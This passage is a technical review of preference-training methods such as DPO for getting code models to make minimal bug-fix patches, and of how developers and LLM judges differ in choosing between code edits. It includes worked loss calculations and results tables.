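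Programs with several injected faults would be an easy source of such cases. Suppose a program has three faults and the tests fail unless a patch fixes them all. A patch that fixes all three is wider than one that fixes two, but only the wider patch passes. Marking it as chosen would teach the model to finish a repair without rewarding padding, because both patches contain only necessary edits. Bugs that the existing tests miss are harder to use this way. In the example with two functions, someone would have to write a test for the second function before the wider patch could be marked as chosen.

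## What a model learns from the pairs

A preference pair records which patch is better, but the training loss determines how the model learns from it. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the likelihoods the model assigns to the two patches. When the patches are nearly identical, as they often are for code edits, the model can widen that gap and still become less likely to write the preferred, narrow fix.

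### The DPO loss

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the loss from a standard reinforcement learning objective, which rewards good answers and penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. For one pair, it is:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(c)/q(c)) − log(p(r)/q(r)) ] )

The chosen answer is c and the rejected one is r. The model being trained gives them probabilities p(c) and p(r), and a frozen copy from before DPO gives them q(c) and q(r). Logarithms are natural, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy, because smaller changes in probability are then enough to make the loss small. Zhu and colleagues set β to 0.1.

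In the `total` example from the first section, the chosen patch deletes the `- 1`, and the rejected patch does the same but adds a check for `None`. Suppose the frozen copy gives them probabilities of 0.20 and 0.30. Before training, p equals q for each patch, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693.

Now suppose training raises p(c) to 0.40 and lowers p(r) to 0.10. The first logarithm is log(0.40/0.20) = 0.693 and the second is log(0.10/0.30) = −1.099. Their difference is 1.792, which becomes 0.179 when multiplied by β. The loss falls to 0.608, and the model now writes the narrow patch four times as often as the larger one.

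### When both answers become less likely

The loss can also fall without the chosen answer becoming more likely. Suppose training instead lowers p(c) to 0.10 and p(r) to 0.01. The loss is then 0.567, which is lower than 0.608, even though the narrow fix is half as likely as before training. The two answers together had 50% of the model's probability at the start and now have 11%. The other 39 percentage points have moved to other answers, which may not work.

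Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They trained three models, each on a single prompt with one-word answers, and the chosen word's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same effect across a whole test set, where the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected answers fell.

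Razin and colleagues' theory predicts more displacement when the model's internal representations of the two answers are similar. They measure this with a similarity score, and removing high-scoring pairs reduced the harm in their experiments. Measures based on shared tokens didn't identify the harmful pairs, so two patches that share 90% of their tokens aren't necessarily a bad pair. However, the score sums over the tokens of each answer, so a rejected patch that contains the whole chosen patch plus extra code would probably score high.

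The position of the shared code also affects the loss. A model writes one token at a time, and each token's probability depends on everything before it. Tokens before the first difference therefore cancel out of the loss, as *TAB-PO* (2026) shows, but identical tokens after it may not cancel. In the `total` example, the answers diverge on the first line of the function body, where the rejected patch adds its `None` check, and both then contain the corrected loop. DPO makes that loop more likely in the chosen answer and less likely after the `None` check, although it is correct in both places. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) describes the same problem in pairs where one program contains an error and DPO also penalizes the correct code after it.

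One remedy is to concentrate the loss on the code that differs. *Focused-DPO* (2025) gives more weight to the error-prone middle of a program, while *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) excludes the tokens that the rejected program shares with the preferred one from the rejected program's loss. Both methods target functional errors, but in a pair about scope, the same masking could limit the penalty to the `None` check.

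*DCRM* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that models learn best from pairs whose answers differ a lot in the desired respect but little overall. A narrow patch paired with a padded copy of itself fits that description well.

### The penalty in DPO-positive

Dai and colleagues trained AdaPatcher with DPO-positive, a variant that adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was at the start:

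loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(c)/q(c)) − log(p(r)/q(r)) ] − λ × max(0, log(q(c)/p(c))) )

The penalty is zero when p(c) is at least q(c), and λ sets its strength. The table below shows both losses for the `total` pair, with illustrative values of 0.1 for β and 0.5 for λ.

| Outcome | p(c) | p(r) | DPO loss | DPO-positive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Chosen answer rises, rejected answer falls | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.608 | 0.608 |
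| Both fall | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.567 | 0.732 |
| Both fall, rejected answer nearly vanishes | 0.10 | 0.000001 | 0.265 | 0.357 |

With the penalty, the third outcome is worse than no training. But *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the protection is incomplete. The penalty depends only on the chosen answer, so the model can outweigh it by making the rejected answer extremely unlikely, as in the last row. The paper's variant replaces p(r) with a weighted average of p(r) and q(r). That average can't approach zero, which limits how much the model gains by suppressing the rejected answer.

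### How answer length enters the loss

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum with one term per token. Longer answers therefore usually have lower log-probabilities. DPO removes this initial difference by subtracting the frozen copy's log-probability, but length still affects training.

Suppose training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.05 in both answers. The chosen version of `total` has 22 tokens, so its log-probability falls by 1.10. The rejected version has 29 tokens, so its log-probability falls by 1.45. The gap widens by 0.35, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.676. If the rejected answer were a 300-token rewrite, its log-probability would fall by 15 and the loss would drop to 0.222. In both cases, the chosen answer becomes a third as likely as before, and the model learns nothing about which edits the bug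 needs.

A model can learn this shortcut whenever the rejected answer is longer, as it usually is in pairs about scope. Zhu and colleagues' ranking slightly weakens the link between length and rejection because it uses distance from the reference, so a repair that rewrites a function into fewer tokens can be the rejected answer.

A loss can instead use the average log-probability per token, as one of the penalties in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) does. (That paper calls its method DPOP, an abbreviation others use for DPO-positive.) However, when a code edit copies most of a long function, a few needless lines would barely change the average.

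### Four training methods on the same bugs

Zhu and colleagues compared DPO with three other ways of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on their damaged programs. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the exact reversal of the injected faults. A second supervised method trained the model on its own repairs, using the three passing repairs closest to the reference out of eight attempts. Reinforcement learning rewarded repairs that passed and subtracted their excess edit distance from the reward.

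Each model was tested on 400 programs with the fault types from training and 400 with the 20 types held out of training. General coding ability was measured on LiveCodeBench, where the untrained model scored 32.6%. Excess distance was calculated only for repairs that passed.

| Method | Familiar faults: passed | Familiar faults: excess distance | Unfamiliar faults: passed | Unfamiliar faults: excess distance | LiveCodeBench change, points |
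|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, exact reversals | 93.2% | 0.002 | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 |
| Supervised, own closest repairs | 78.2% | 0.100 | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| DPO | 75.2% | 0.021 | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 0.046 | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 |

Training on exact reversals mostly taught the model to undo the 14 fault types it had seen. It failed more than half of the unfamiliar tasks, so its tiny edits there were of little use.

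On unfamiliar faults, DPO and reinforcement learning differed in correctness by only 0.5 points, or two programs out of 400, but DPO's excess distance was almost twice as large. As a rough baseline, a model that Zhu and colleagues rewarded only for passing tests had an excess of 0.189. DPO had made smaller edits than reinforcement learning on familiar faults, so much of what it learned about edit size applied only to those faults.

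The second supervised method, like DPO, learns from the model's closest passing repairs, so comparing the two gives some idea of what the rejected answers contribute. DPO's excess was 79% lower than the supervised method's on familiar faults, but only 14% lower on unfamiliar ones.

A likely reason reinforcement learning did better than DPO is that it keeps scoring new attempts, including failures, as the model changes, while DPO used a fixed set of pairs in which both answers passed. The number of samples doesn't explain the difference. Reinforcement learning used 16 attempts per program, but a version with eight still passed 76.3% of the unfamiliar tasks with an excess of 0.030.

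Zhu and colleagues reported one value of β and didn't search widely over training settings, so the comparison doesn't show how well DPO could do with better ones. The trade-off also changed in the one-fault rerun described in the previous section, where DPO made smaller edits than reinforcement learning but repaired fewer programs.

On the unfamiliar faults, DPO-positive reduced the excess to 0.064 but passed only 71.8% of the tasks, 28 programs fewer than ordinary DPO. A second run used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. That run passed 78.3% with an excess of 0.082, close to ordinary DPO on both measures. Pass rates don't measure the probabilities of the chosen answers, so we can't tell whether displacement caused the losses in either DPO or DPO-positive.

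### RECAP: trimming first, then restoring correctness

Preference training improved correctness much more in RECAP, the patch trimmer. Luo and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and applied it to patches from four repair systems: Agentless, SWE-agent, Moatless and OpenHands. The table gives averages over the four systems on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

| Patches | Lines changed, compared with developers' patches | Issues resolved |
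|---|---|---|
| Original | +242% | 325 |
| Trimmed by the untrained model | +37% | 293 |
| Trimmed after supervised training | +15% | 276 |
| Trimmed after supervised training and DPO | +4% | 332 |
| Same model, with a judge deciding when to trim | +10% | 333 |

Most of the reduction needed no training. Training removed a further 33 points, 22 through supervised training and 11 through DPO. DPO's larger contribution was to correctness. The untrained model broke many working patches and supervised training made this worse, but after DPO the trimmed patches resolved slightly more issues than the originals.

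SWE-agent, whose original patches averaged +691%, dominates the size figures. Without it, trimming with the final model takes the average size from +93% to −3%. DPO restored 84 resolved issues on SWE-agent's patches but raised their average size from +11% to +25%, while it made the other three systems' patches smaller.

The ablation has neither a run with DPO alone nor a run that only continued supervised training on the 411 developer patches in the preference data. Without the second run, it's hard to know how much of the recovery came from contrasting good patches with bad ones and how much came from seeing more good patches.

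The method also worked with other models, though less well. Patches trimmed by a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model averaged +34% and resolved 325 issues, while those trimmed by a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model averaged +46% and resolved 321.

In the judge-guided mode, a model judge reads the patch before trimming. If the patch looks wrong, the judge sends it to the trimmer, which might repair it. If it looks correct and minimal, the judge leaves it alone. If it looks correct but oversized, the judge sends it to the trimmer only if it considers the risk low. Across the four systems, this reduced the number of working patches that trimming broke from 93 to 74, but also reduced the number of failing patches that trimming repaired from 121 to 107. The net gain was only five resolved issues out of 2,000 attempts, and the patches were somewhat larger.

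Running tests was a much stronger safeguard. A third mode, which keeps the trimmed patch only if it passes the benchmark's own tests, resolved 115 more issues than the original systems did. But developers wouldn't have those tests for a newly reported bug.

### AdaPatcher's small gain and an alternative without pairs

In AdaPatcher, preference training made almost no difference. With CodeLlama-7B in both stages, the full system repaired 31.95% of the 1,668 test programs and kept 57.18% of lines on average. Without preference training, it repaired 32.07%, about two more programs, and kept 56.78% of lines. These differences are small enough to be noise. Training the model to use marked bug locations mattered more. When Dai and colleagues left out that step, the share of programs repaired fell by 3.9 points and the share of lines kept fell by 2.8.

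Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PAFT*, aim for small edits without preference pairs. Their method uses ordinary pairs of buggy and fixed code. It matches the two token by token and gives extra weight to the tokens in the fix that also appear in the buggy version:

loss = Σ(w × −log p) / Σw

Here p is the probability of each token, and w is 2 for a copied token and 1 for any other. In one example, the fix replaces `break` with `continue`, so `continue` gets a weight of 1 and the copied code around it gets 2. The repair gets less weight because the aim is to make copying the model's default. The method trains on the prompt as well as the answer, and presents small fixes before large ones.

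Yang and colleagues trained three models on 1,535 examples and tested them on two sets of Java bugs. In all six combinations, PAFT produced passing repairs more often than standard supervised fine-tuning, and those repairs changed fewer characters. The researchers also compared PAFT with AdaPatcher on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs, using DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

| Method | Passed on one attempt | Average edit distance | Median edit distance | Lines kept |
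|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 5.8% | 142.9 | 113.0 | 70.7% |
| Standard supervised fine-tuning | 6.1% | 93.5 | 73.5 | 70.6% |
| AdaPatcher | 5.9% | 112.4 | 61.0 | 79.3% |
| PAFT | 10.1% | 80.7 | 42.0 | 76.3% |

PAFT beat AdaPatcher on correctness and edit distance, but AdaPatcher kept more lines intact. The methods solved different bugs, so their edit sizes aren't perfectly comparable.

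The extra weight seems to help, though its effect is smaller than it looks in the ablation. Standard fine-tuning gave an average edit distance of 93.5. Presenting small fixes first raised it to 111.2, and adding the weight then cut it to 80.7. Increasing the weight to 4 reduced the pass rate to 8.2% and raised the distance to 106.9.

These results also suggest that supervised training doesn't have to fail as it did in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Zhu and colleagues used examples from 14 mechanical fault types, which are easy to memorize. Yang and colleagues used corrections of programs from a tutoring dataset, and standard fine-tuning left the pass rate on real bugs nearly unchanged. About half of the corrections changed more than ten lines.

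### Asking for a small edit instead

A developer can also state the preference for targeted patches in the prompt. The evidence on whether this works appears contradictory. A preservation clause reduced over-editing in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, but Luo and colleagues found no such benefit among repair systems explicitly told to keep patches small.

Zhu and colleagues changed the request only by adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" at the end. The excess fell in all 50 model settings, and the pass rate rose in 40. The excess for GPT-5.5 at high effort fell by nearly half, from 0.299 to 0.159, while the excess for Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits, changed little.

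The exact wording matters too, at least for Qwen3-14B, the one model on which they tried several versions.

| Instruction | Passed | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the function | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

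The three-line limit suits this benchmark because no reference patch changes more than two lines, but on real bugs a fixed limit could exclude the correct fix. Zhu and colleagues tested these instructions on different models and bugs than they used for the training methods, so the results don't show whether DPO works better than a well-worded request.

Luo and colleagues compared different systems, and the developers of one may have added the instruction because it produced large patches, which would hide any benefit. The result also depends on how patch size is measured. Systems with explicit instructions had slightly larger patches than systems without them when measured by lines added plus lines removed, but smaller ones (+168% versus +194%) when measured by lines added minus lines removed. Systems that only hinted at small patches had the smallest on both measures, at +50% and +10% respectively.

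Yang and colleagues' test is closer to Zhu and colleagues' design, since it adds the phrase "with the minimal change" to the request for one model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Average edit distance rose from 142.9 to 148.6, while the median fell from 113.0 to 104.5. The pass rate rose from 5.8% to 8.3%, so the averages with and without the phrase cover different sets of repaired bugs.

Instructions can reduce the size of repository patches when the task is to trim an existing one. The untrained Qwen model did this in RECAP's ablation, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, prompted with the same material, brought the average down to +18%. But after Claude's trimming, each system resolved 29 to 44 fewer issues, whereas Zhu and colleagues' request for small edits slightly improved correctness. A likely reason is that their bugs need changes to only a line or two, so a model that makes few edits seldom omits anything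 essential. A repository patch can have several necessary parts, and a model told to shorten it can easily remove one.

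## Which edits developers choose and which model judges choose

Training models to make smaller edits is worthwhile only if developers want them. In two experiments with working bug fixes, people usually preferred the patch that changed less. It's less clear what developers prefer when they request an edit in their own editor, and 13 model judges could barely predict which edits they chose there.

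### Choosing between two working repairs

Zhu and colleagues showed three developers 100 pairs of repairs. Both repairs in a pair fixed the same damaged program and passed its tests. The developers had five to ten years of experience and didn't know which models had written the repairs or how the repairs ranked on any measure. Zhu and colleagues also balanced the order in which the two repairs appeared.

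For each pair, the developers answered the two questions in the table. Zhu and colleagues then checked how often the majority chose the patch with the lower excess edit distance, leaving out ties and pairs without a majority. They did the same for added cognitive complexity, a score that rises when a patch adds branches, loops or nesting.

| Question | Majority chose the lower excess distance | Majority chose the lower added complexity | All three developers agreed |
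|---|---|---|---|
| Which patch is easier to review and understand? | 94.8% | 72.7% | 77 of 100 pairs |
| Which patch more faithfully preserves the original implementation? | 96.9% | 69.2% | 89 of 100 pairs |

The result for ease of review is more informative than the result for faithfulness. A patch that preserves the original code is almost by definition small, so close agreement on faithfulness was expected. But the developers also nearly always found the smaller patch easier to understand, which its size doesn't guarantee.

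The test is limited because the three developers were acquaintances of the researchers and the functions were short. Zhu and colleagues also didn't ask which patch the developers would rather have in their own code. Someone might find an extra check tedious to review and still want to keep it.

Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on 50 real Java bugs from Defects4J. Three annotators with doctorates in computer science chose the more reasonable of two passing patches. The researchers told them to favor patches that avoided unnecessary modifications, so the test shows which measures of size match people's sense of what is unnecessary, but not whether people favor small patches without being told to.

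The table gives the range of Cohen's κ across the three annotators, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The second round used only pairs on which a measure disagreed with at least one other indicator of size. These pairs varied by measure, so the figures in the last column aren't strictly comparable.

| Measure | Random pairs | Pairs with conflicting measures |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance in characters | 0.65 to 0.87 | 0.68 to 0.84 |
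| Share of lines kept | 0.68 to 0.92 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| Number of changed lines | 0.36 to 0.51 | −0.14 to 0.13 |
| Number of changed tokens | 0.19 to 0.34 | −0.03 to 0.05 |

Line counts and edit distance can rank the same two edits differently. Renaming a one-letter variable on five lines counts as ten changed lines but may alter only five characters, while rewriting one long line counts as two changed lines but may alter dozens. The annotators' choices followed the amount of rewritten text much more closely than the number of changed lines, so ranking preference pairs by changed lines could mislabel many close cases.

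The poor result for tokens isn't necessarily evidence against Zhu and colleagues' measure, which counts only the tokens that differ. Yang and colleagues seem to count every token on a changed line, since their averages come to about ten changed tokens per changed line.

### What maintainers merge

Project maintainers also choose between changes when they merge or reject pull requests (proposed changes to a project), but their decisions are less strongly linked to the size of the change. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Ehsani and colleagues which found that maintainers merged agents' larger changes less often. But *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) analyzed 31,268 closed pull requests from agents and found no significant association between merging and the number of files or directories changed. Each additional commit reduced the odds of merging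 by about 5%.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared merged and rejected fixes for performance problems. Merged fixes differed in size from rejected ones for Copilot, but not for Codex or Devin. The share of deleted lines differed more consistently, at 26% in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones. Maintainers may therefore care less about the total size of a fix than about whether it replaces existing code or only adds to it. But pull requests differ in purpose and correctness, so these correlations don't isolate the effect of size as well as a comparison of two working repairs does.

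### How TRACE compares people with judges

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRACE, a method for identifying how the preferences of people and model judges differ, and applied it to code completion, chat and instructed edits, with 500 human choices for each.

The edits come from a VS Code extension that Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built for *EDIT-Bench*, a test of code editing. A user highlights some code, types an instruction such as "do not use R style, use python style", and chooses between edits from two models. Users were working on their own code, so their choices are more realistic than questionnaire answers.

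For the edits, TRACE works as follows:

1. GPT-4o describes how the two answers differ in a sample of 90 pairs. Three engineers also review 30 pairs and explain their preferences. A model merges all of this into ten criteria, including clarity, brevity and robustness.
2. GPT-5.1 scores every pair on every criterion. The score is −1 if the first answer does better, 1 if the second does, and 0 if they are equal. GPT-5.1 sees each pair in both orders, and any score that doesn't reverse with the order becomes 0.
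3. A logistic regression estimates how well the scores predict the users' choices. A separate regression does the same for each judge.
4. The researchers subtract the users' coefficient for each criterion from the judge's.

Leaving out any constant term, each regression has this form:

P(second answer chosen) = σ(b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + b₁₀s₁₀)

The s values are the scores, the b values are the coefficients, and σ turns the sum into a probability, as in the DPO loss. Suppose two edits are equal except that the second is clearer. If the users' coefficient for clarity is 0.6, they choose the clearer edit 65% of the time. A judge with a coefficient of 0.1 chooses it 52% of the time. The gap is −0.5, so the judge gives clarity less weight than the users do.

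The model judges had no rubric. For each pair of edits, Mittal and colleagues gave them the instruction, the highlighted code, the rest of the file and both edits, and asked which edit was better. They told the judges not to let order or length influence the decision, but did not mention unrequested changes.

### How well the judges predicted users' choices

The 13 judges were general models, models trained to judge, and reward models, which score each answer separately or compare two answers without writing an explanation. Mittal and colleagues showed the judges each pair in both orders. Order-consistent accuracy is the share of correct predictions among pairs where the judge chose the same edit both times. The middle column below is calculated from the two accuracies.

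| Judge | Order-consistent accuracy | Same edit chosen in both orders | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53.8% | 77% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5 | 53.4% | 76% | 40.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 72% | 38.8% |
| o3-mini | 53.2% | 69% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 64% | 34.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.8% | 61% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0% | 55% | 28.6% |
| Skywork Critic | 56.1% | 57% | 32.0% |
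| Atla Selene 1 Mini | 51.8% | 61% | 31.6% |
| Atla Selene 1 | 54.4% | 56% | 30.4% |
| Prometheus 2 | 52.2% | 50% | 26.0% |
| PairRM (reward model) | 47.0% | 100% | 47.0% |
| GRM-Gemma-2B (reward model) | 45.8% | 100% | 45.8% |

GPT-5 chose the same edit in both orders for about 382 of the 500 pairs, and it agreed with the user on 204 of those (53.4%). For the other 118 pairs, it changed its choice when the order changed or gave no valid answer. Overall accuracy counts these 118 pairs as errors, so it can fall below the 50% expected from random guessing.

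None of the judges clearly beat guessing on edits. Skywork Critic had the highest order-consistent accuracy, but it was measured on only about 285 pairs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 62%. Its score is also more likely to be partly luck because it was the best of 13 judges. The judges did better in the other settings, with a best order-consistent accuracy of 68.1% for completions and 67.4% for chat.

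Some prompts were also too long for some judges. Skywork Critic's overall accuracy was 33.8% when the prompt fit and 25.2% when Mittal and colleagues had to truncate it, so truncation explains only a small part of the low accuracy.

People found the users' choices hard to predict too. A majority of human annotators agreed with the original user on 20 of 30 edits (66.7%). With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be from 49% to 81%. Mittal and colleagues put the human advantage over the best judge at 15.9 points, but the gap in overall accuracy works out to 19.7 points from their own figures. The advantage over Skywork Critic's order-consistent accuracy is only 10.6 points.

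Users' choices may also depend on order. Chi and colleagues report that users of the extension chose the left edit 50.8% of the time, the right edit 34.6% of the time, and neither 14.6% of the time. If the edits on both sides were equally good on average, roughly a fifth of those who made a choice took the left edit regardless of quality. Even an ideal judge would then match only about 90% of the choices. Mittal and colleagues kept only the completion cases where the user took the second option, to exclude people who accepted the first without comparing, but they describe no such filter for edits.

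### What the judges valued in edits

Mittal and colleagues report that model judges gave too little weight to clarity in edits. They take this to mean that the judges mainly assessed whether an edit was applied correctly and minimally, while developers also saw it as a chance to make the code more readable. If so, the judges already gave more weight to keeping edits small than developers did, and a rubric that penalized unrequested changes could move their ratings further from what developers want.

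The paper's introduction, however, describes developers as expecting precise changes. In its opening example, the developer prefers an edit with more comments and less robustness, while the judge prefers the opposite. The example doesn't fit a simple contrast between minimal and thorough edits, because the developer wanted more text but less defensive code.

Results for individual judges are also mixed. For edits, Mittal and colleagues found six cases where the 95% confidence interval for a judge's coefficient excluded the users' coefficient.

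| Judge | Criterion | Judge's coefficient minus users' |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Explicitness and clarity | −0.534 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Explicitness and clarity | −0.431 |
| Skywork Critic | Explicitness and clarity | +0.489 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | Data and type management | +0.379 |
| GPT-4o | Conformance to standards | +0.364 |
| Skywork Critic | Modularity and abstraction | +0.347 |

Two judges gave clarity less weight than developers did, but Skywork Critic gave it more. The other differences don't suggest that judges prefer minimal edits either. Data and type management covers careful type conversion and error handling, and modularity favors splitting code into separate functions, both of which often make patches longer. No judge differed detectably from developers on brevity, instruction fidelity or robustness.

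Six gaps is also about what chance would produce. Comparing 13 judges on ten criteria takes 130 tests, and at the 5% level six or seven would appear significant even if no judge differed from the users. The test also treats the users' coefficients as exact, although they are estimated from only 500 choices, which makes false gaps even more likely. The evidence that judges and people differ is stronger for completions, which had 16 detectable gaps, and for chat, which had 13.

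In completions, five judges underweighted clarity by 0.50 to 0.92. In one example, a function counts how many consecutive days a stock price has stayed at or below its current level. The user chose a version that sets the first day's value explicitly. Eight judges gave the same answer regardless of the order in which the versions appeared, and five of them chose a version with simpler control flow that leaves this value implicit. Mittal and colleagues' reading fits this evidence better, but a completion adds new code instead of changing a working function.

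None of TRACE's ten criteria for edits measures how much of the original code changed. Its example of brevity is choosing `return sum(xs)` over a loop that adds up the same numbers, but this is the larger edit if the original function already contains the loop and needs only a one-token fix. Its example of clarity is choosing `active_users = len(u)`, with a comment above it, over `a = len(u)`. A user who asked for readable code would welcome the name and the comment, but in a bug fix they could be unrequested changes. TRACE therefore can't establish whether users or judges preferred smaller patches.

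### Explanations in chat

The bias is more consistent in the chat results. GPT-5, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Skywork Critic all overweighted code explanation, by 0.28 to 0.36, and no judge detectably underweighted it. Mittal and colleagues summarize the difference by saying that judges prefer longer explanations while people prefer shorter ones. People also gave more weight than judges did to technical detail specific to their problem.

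This happened even though Mittal and colleagues told the judges to ignore length. A judge can follow that instruction and still favor a detailed explanation, because it may treat the detail as a sign of quality. It could favor a patch with many checks and comments for the same reason.

But the result doesn't directly apply to edits. The VS Code extension asked models to return only code, so they had little room to explain an edit outside code comments. The median chat answer was about ten times as long as the median edit. A judge that rewards an extra paragraph in chat might not reward an extra helper function in a patch.

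### Why the two studies point in different directions

Zhu and colleagues asked about ease of review and faithfulness to the original, which both favor a small patch. The extension's users were choosing code to use immediately. A reviewer has to check every changed line, but someone who will keep working in the same function may welcome a clearer name or a useful comment.

The requests differed too. Every task in Zhu and colleagues' test was a bug that a change of one or two lines could fix. Chi and colleagues classify 43% of EDIT-Bench requests as additions, 27% as modifications, 22% as bug fixes and 8% as optimizations. A request to "add example usage" has no obvious smallest correct answer, so it is harder to say whether a response is an over-edit.

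Many users may also have cared more about whether an edit worked than about its size. Both repairs in each of Zhu and colleagues' pairs passed the tests, but nobody tested the edits in TRACE before users chose between them. When Chi and colleagues built tests for some of the more challenging requests, the best of 40 models solved only 64.8% of them.

The extension also limited the kinds of over-editing users could see. It asked each model to rewrite only the highlighted section, which had a median length of 138 tokens in a file of about 4,500. Users' choices can therefore reveal preferences about rewriting within that section, but little about edits elsewhere in the file.

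Zhu and colleagues' test, though small, is therefore the better guide for a judge that grades bug fixes. For open-ended requests, a judge that always prefers the smaller edit could reject code that users want. Giving model judges Zhu and colleagues' 100 pairs and asking them the same two questions would allow a more direct comparison.

The judges would also need to be newer, because later models have replaced the general-purpose judges in TRACE. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), for instance, uses three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers and lets them run tests, which TRACE's judges couldn't do.

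*Merged, Not Measured* provides some evidence that a model judge can predict developers' decisions much better than TRACE suggests. The judge saw pairs of fixes from the same repository and agent, one merged and one rejected, without knowing which was which. It picked the merged fix in 33 of 40 pairs, a better result than choosing by any measured feature of the patches. But merged fixes may also be more correct or more useful than rejected ones, so a judge could do well on this test without sharing developers' preference for small patches.

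## How length and apparent thoroughness sway model judges of code

A model judge may be right to pick the larger of two patches, since it might fix something the smaller one missed. But the judge might also favor it for being long or looking careful. A simple comparison of long and short patches can't separate these explanations.

### Three kinds of extra code

The loop in the `total` function from the first section ignores the last number in a list. Suppose an issue reports this bug in both `total` and a similar function, `average`. A patch that corrects `total` could get longer in three ways.

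| Addition to the fix for `total` | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| The same correction in `average` | Needed content, because the issue asks for it |
| `x = xs[i]` on one line and `s += x` on the next | Length, because the loop does the same thing in more lines |
| A check for `None`, a log message and a comment | Signs of care that nobody requested |

Length bias is a judge's tendency to favor an answer for being longer, regardless of its quality. Thoroughness bias is a tendency to reward signs of care whether or not the task needs them. The two are hard to tell apart because adding a check or a comment also makes the patch longer. Whether an addition is needed also depends on the code around it. For example, a `None` check is necessary if callers do pass `None`. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) makes a similar distinction by sorting surplus lines into categories,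 with one for needless documentation and another for the same fix written in more code.

### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges don't reward length itself so much as the information that longer answers usually contain. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer has two parts:

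quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness and consistency, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the answer is to predict from the request. Pasting the same text twice makes an answer longer but adds almost no information.

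One study tested how the length and content of answers affect their win rate on 805 general instructions, using GPT-4 both to write the answers and to judge them. Unmodified answers have a win rate of 50% by definition. Pasting each answer three times in a row lowered the win rate below 50%, and asking for long answers full of broad, unrelated details lowered it well below 50%. But answers that covered the topic in detail beat the unmodified ones, which beat concise ones. A prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate to 70.16%.

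The judge favored long answers only when the extra text seemed relevant. Some of that preference may be justified, because a detailed answer can be more useful.

The same reasoning applies to GPT-5.4's 60-line patch for a bug that needed a one-line change. The extra lines add information, so the patch has more information mass than a one-line fix. Its desirability depends on whether the judge treats the extra code as useful detail or as unrelated to the bug. The scores below are invented.

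| How the judge sees the extra code | One-line fix | 60-line patch | Preferred patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful detail | 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 | 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 | 60-line patch |
| Unrelated to the bug | 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | One-line fix |

The account could explain why two judges rank these patches differently, but it doesn't predict which patch a given judge will prefer. Because desirability is defined as the judge's willingness to accept an answer, low desirability can explain any loss after the fact. The formula also adds a probability to an entropy, although the two have no common scale, and Hu and colleagues assume this sum instead of deriving it.

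### Padded chat answers

Model judges differ in how they respond to length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on 50 pairs of answers to the same questions. The shorter answers averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178. Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the longer versions to add elaboration but no new facts, so an unbiased judge should call each pair a tie.

The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one:

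b = P(prefers longer) − P(prefers shorter)

One measure of length bias is the share of comparisons in which a judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The score runs from −1 to 1, and ties count toward neither share but remain in the total. A judge that chose the longer answer 30 times, the shorter one 8 times and a tie 12 times would score (30 − 8)/50 = +0.44. A judge that chose the longer answer 36 times and the shorter one 14 times, with no ties, would get the same score.

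As a control, Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length and checked whether the judges preferred the complete versions.

| Judge | Bias with a plain prompt | Bias with reasoning and a rubric | Preferred the complete answer in the control (plain prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
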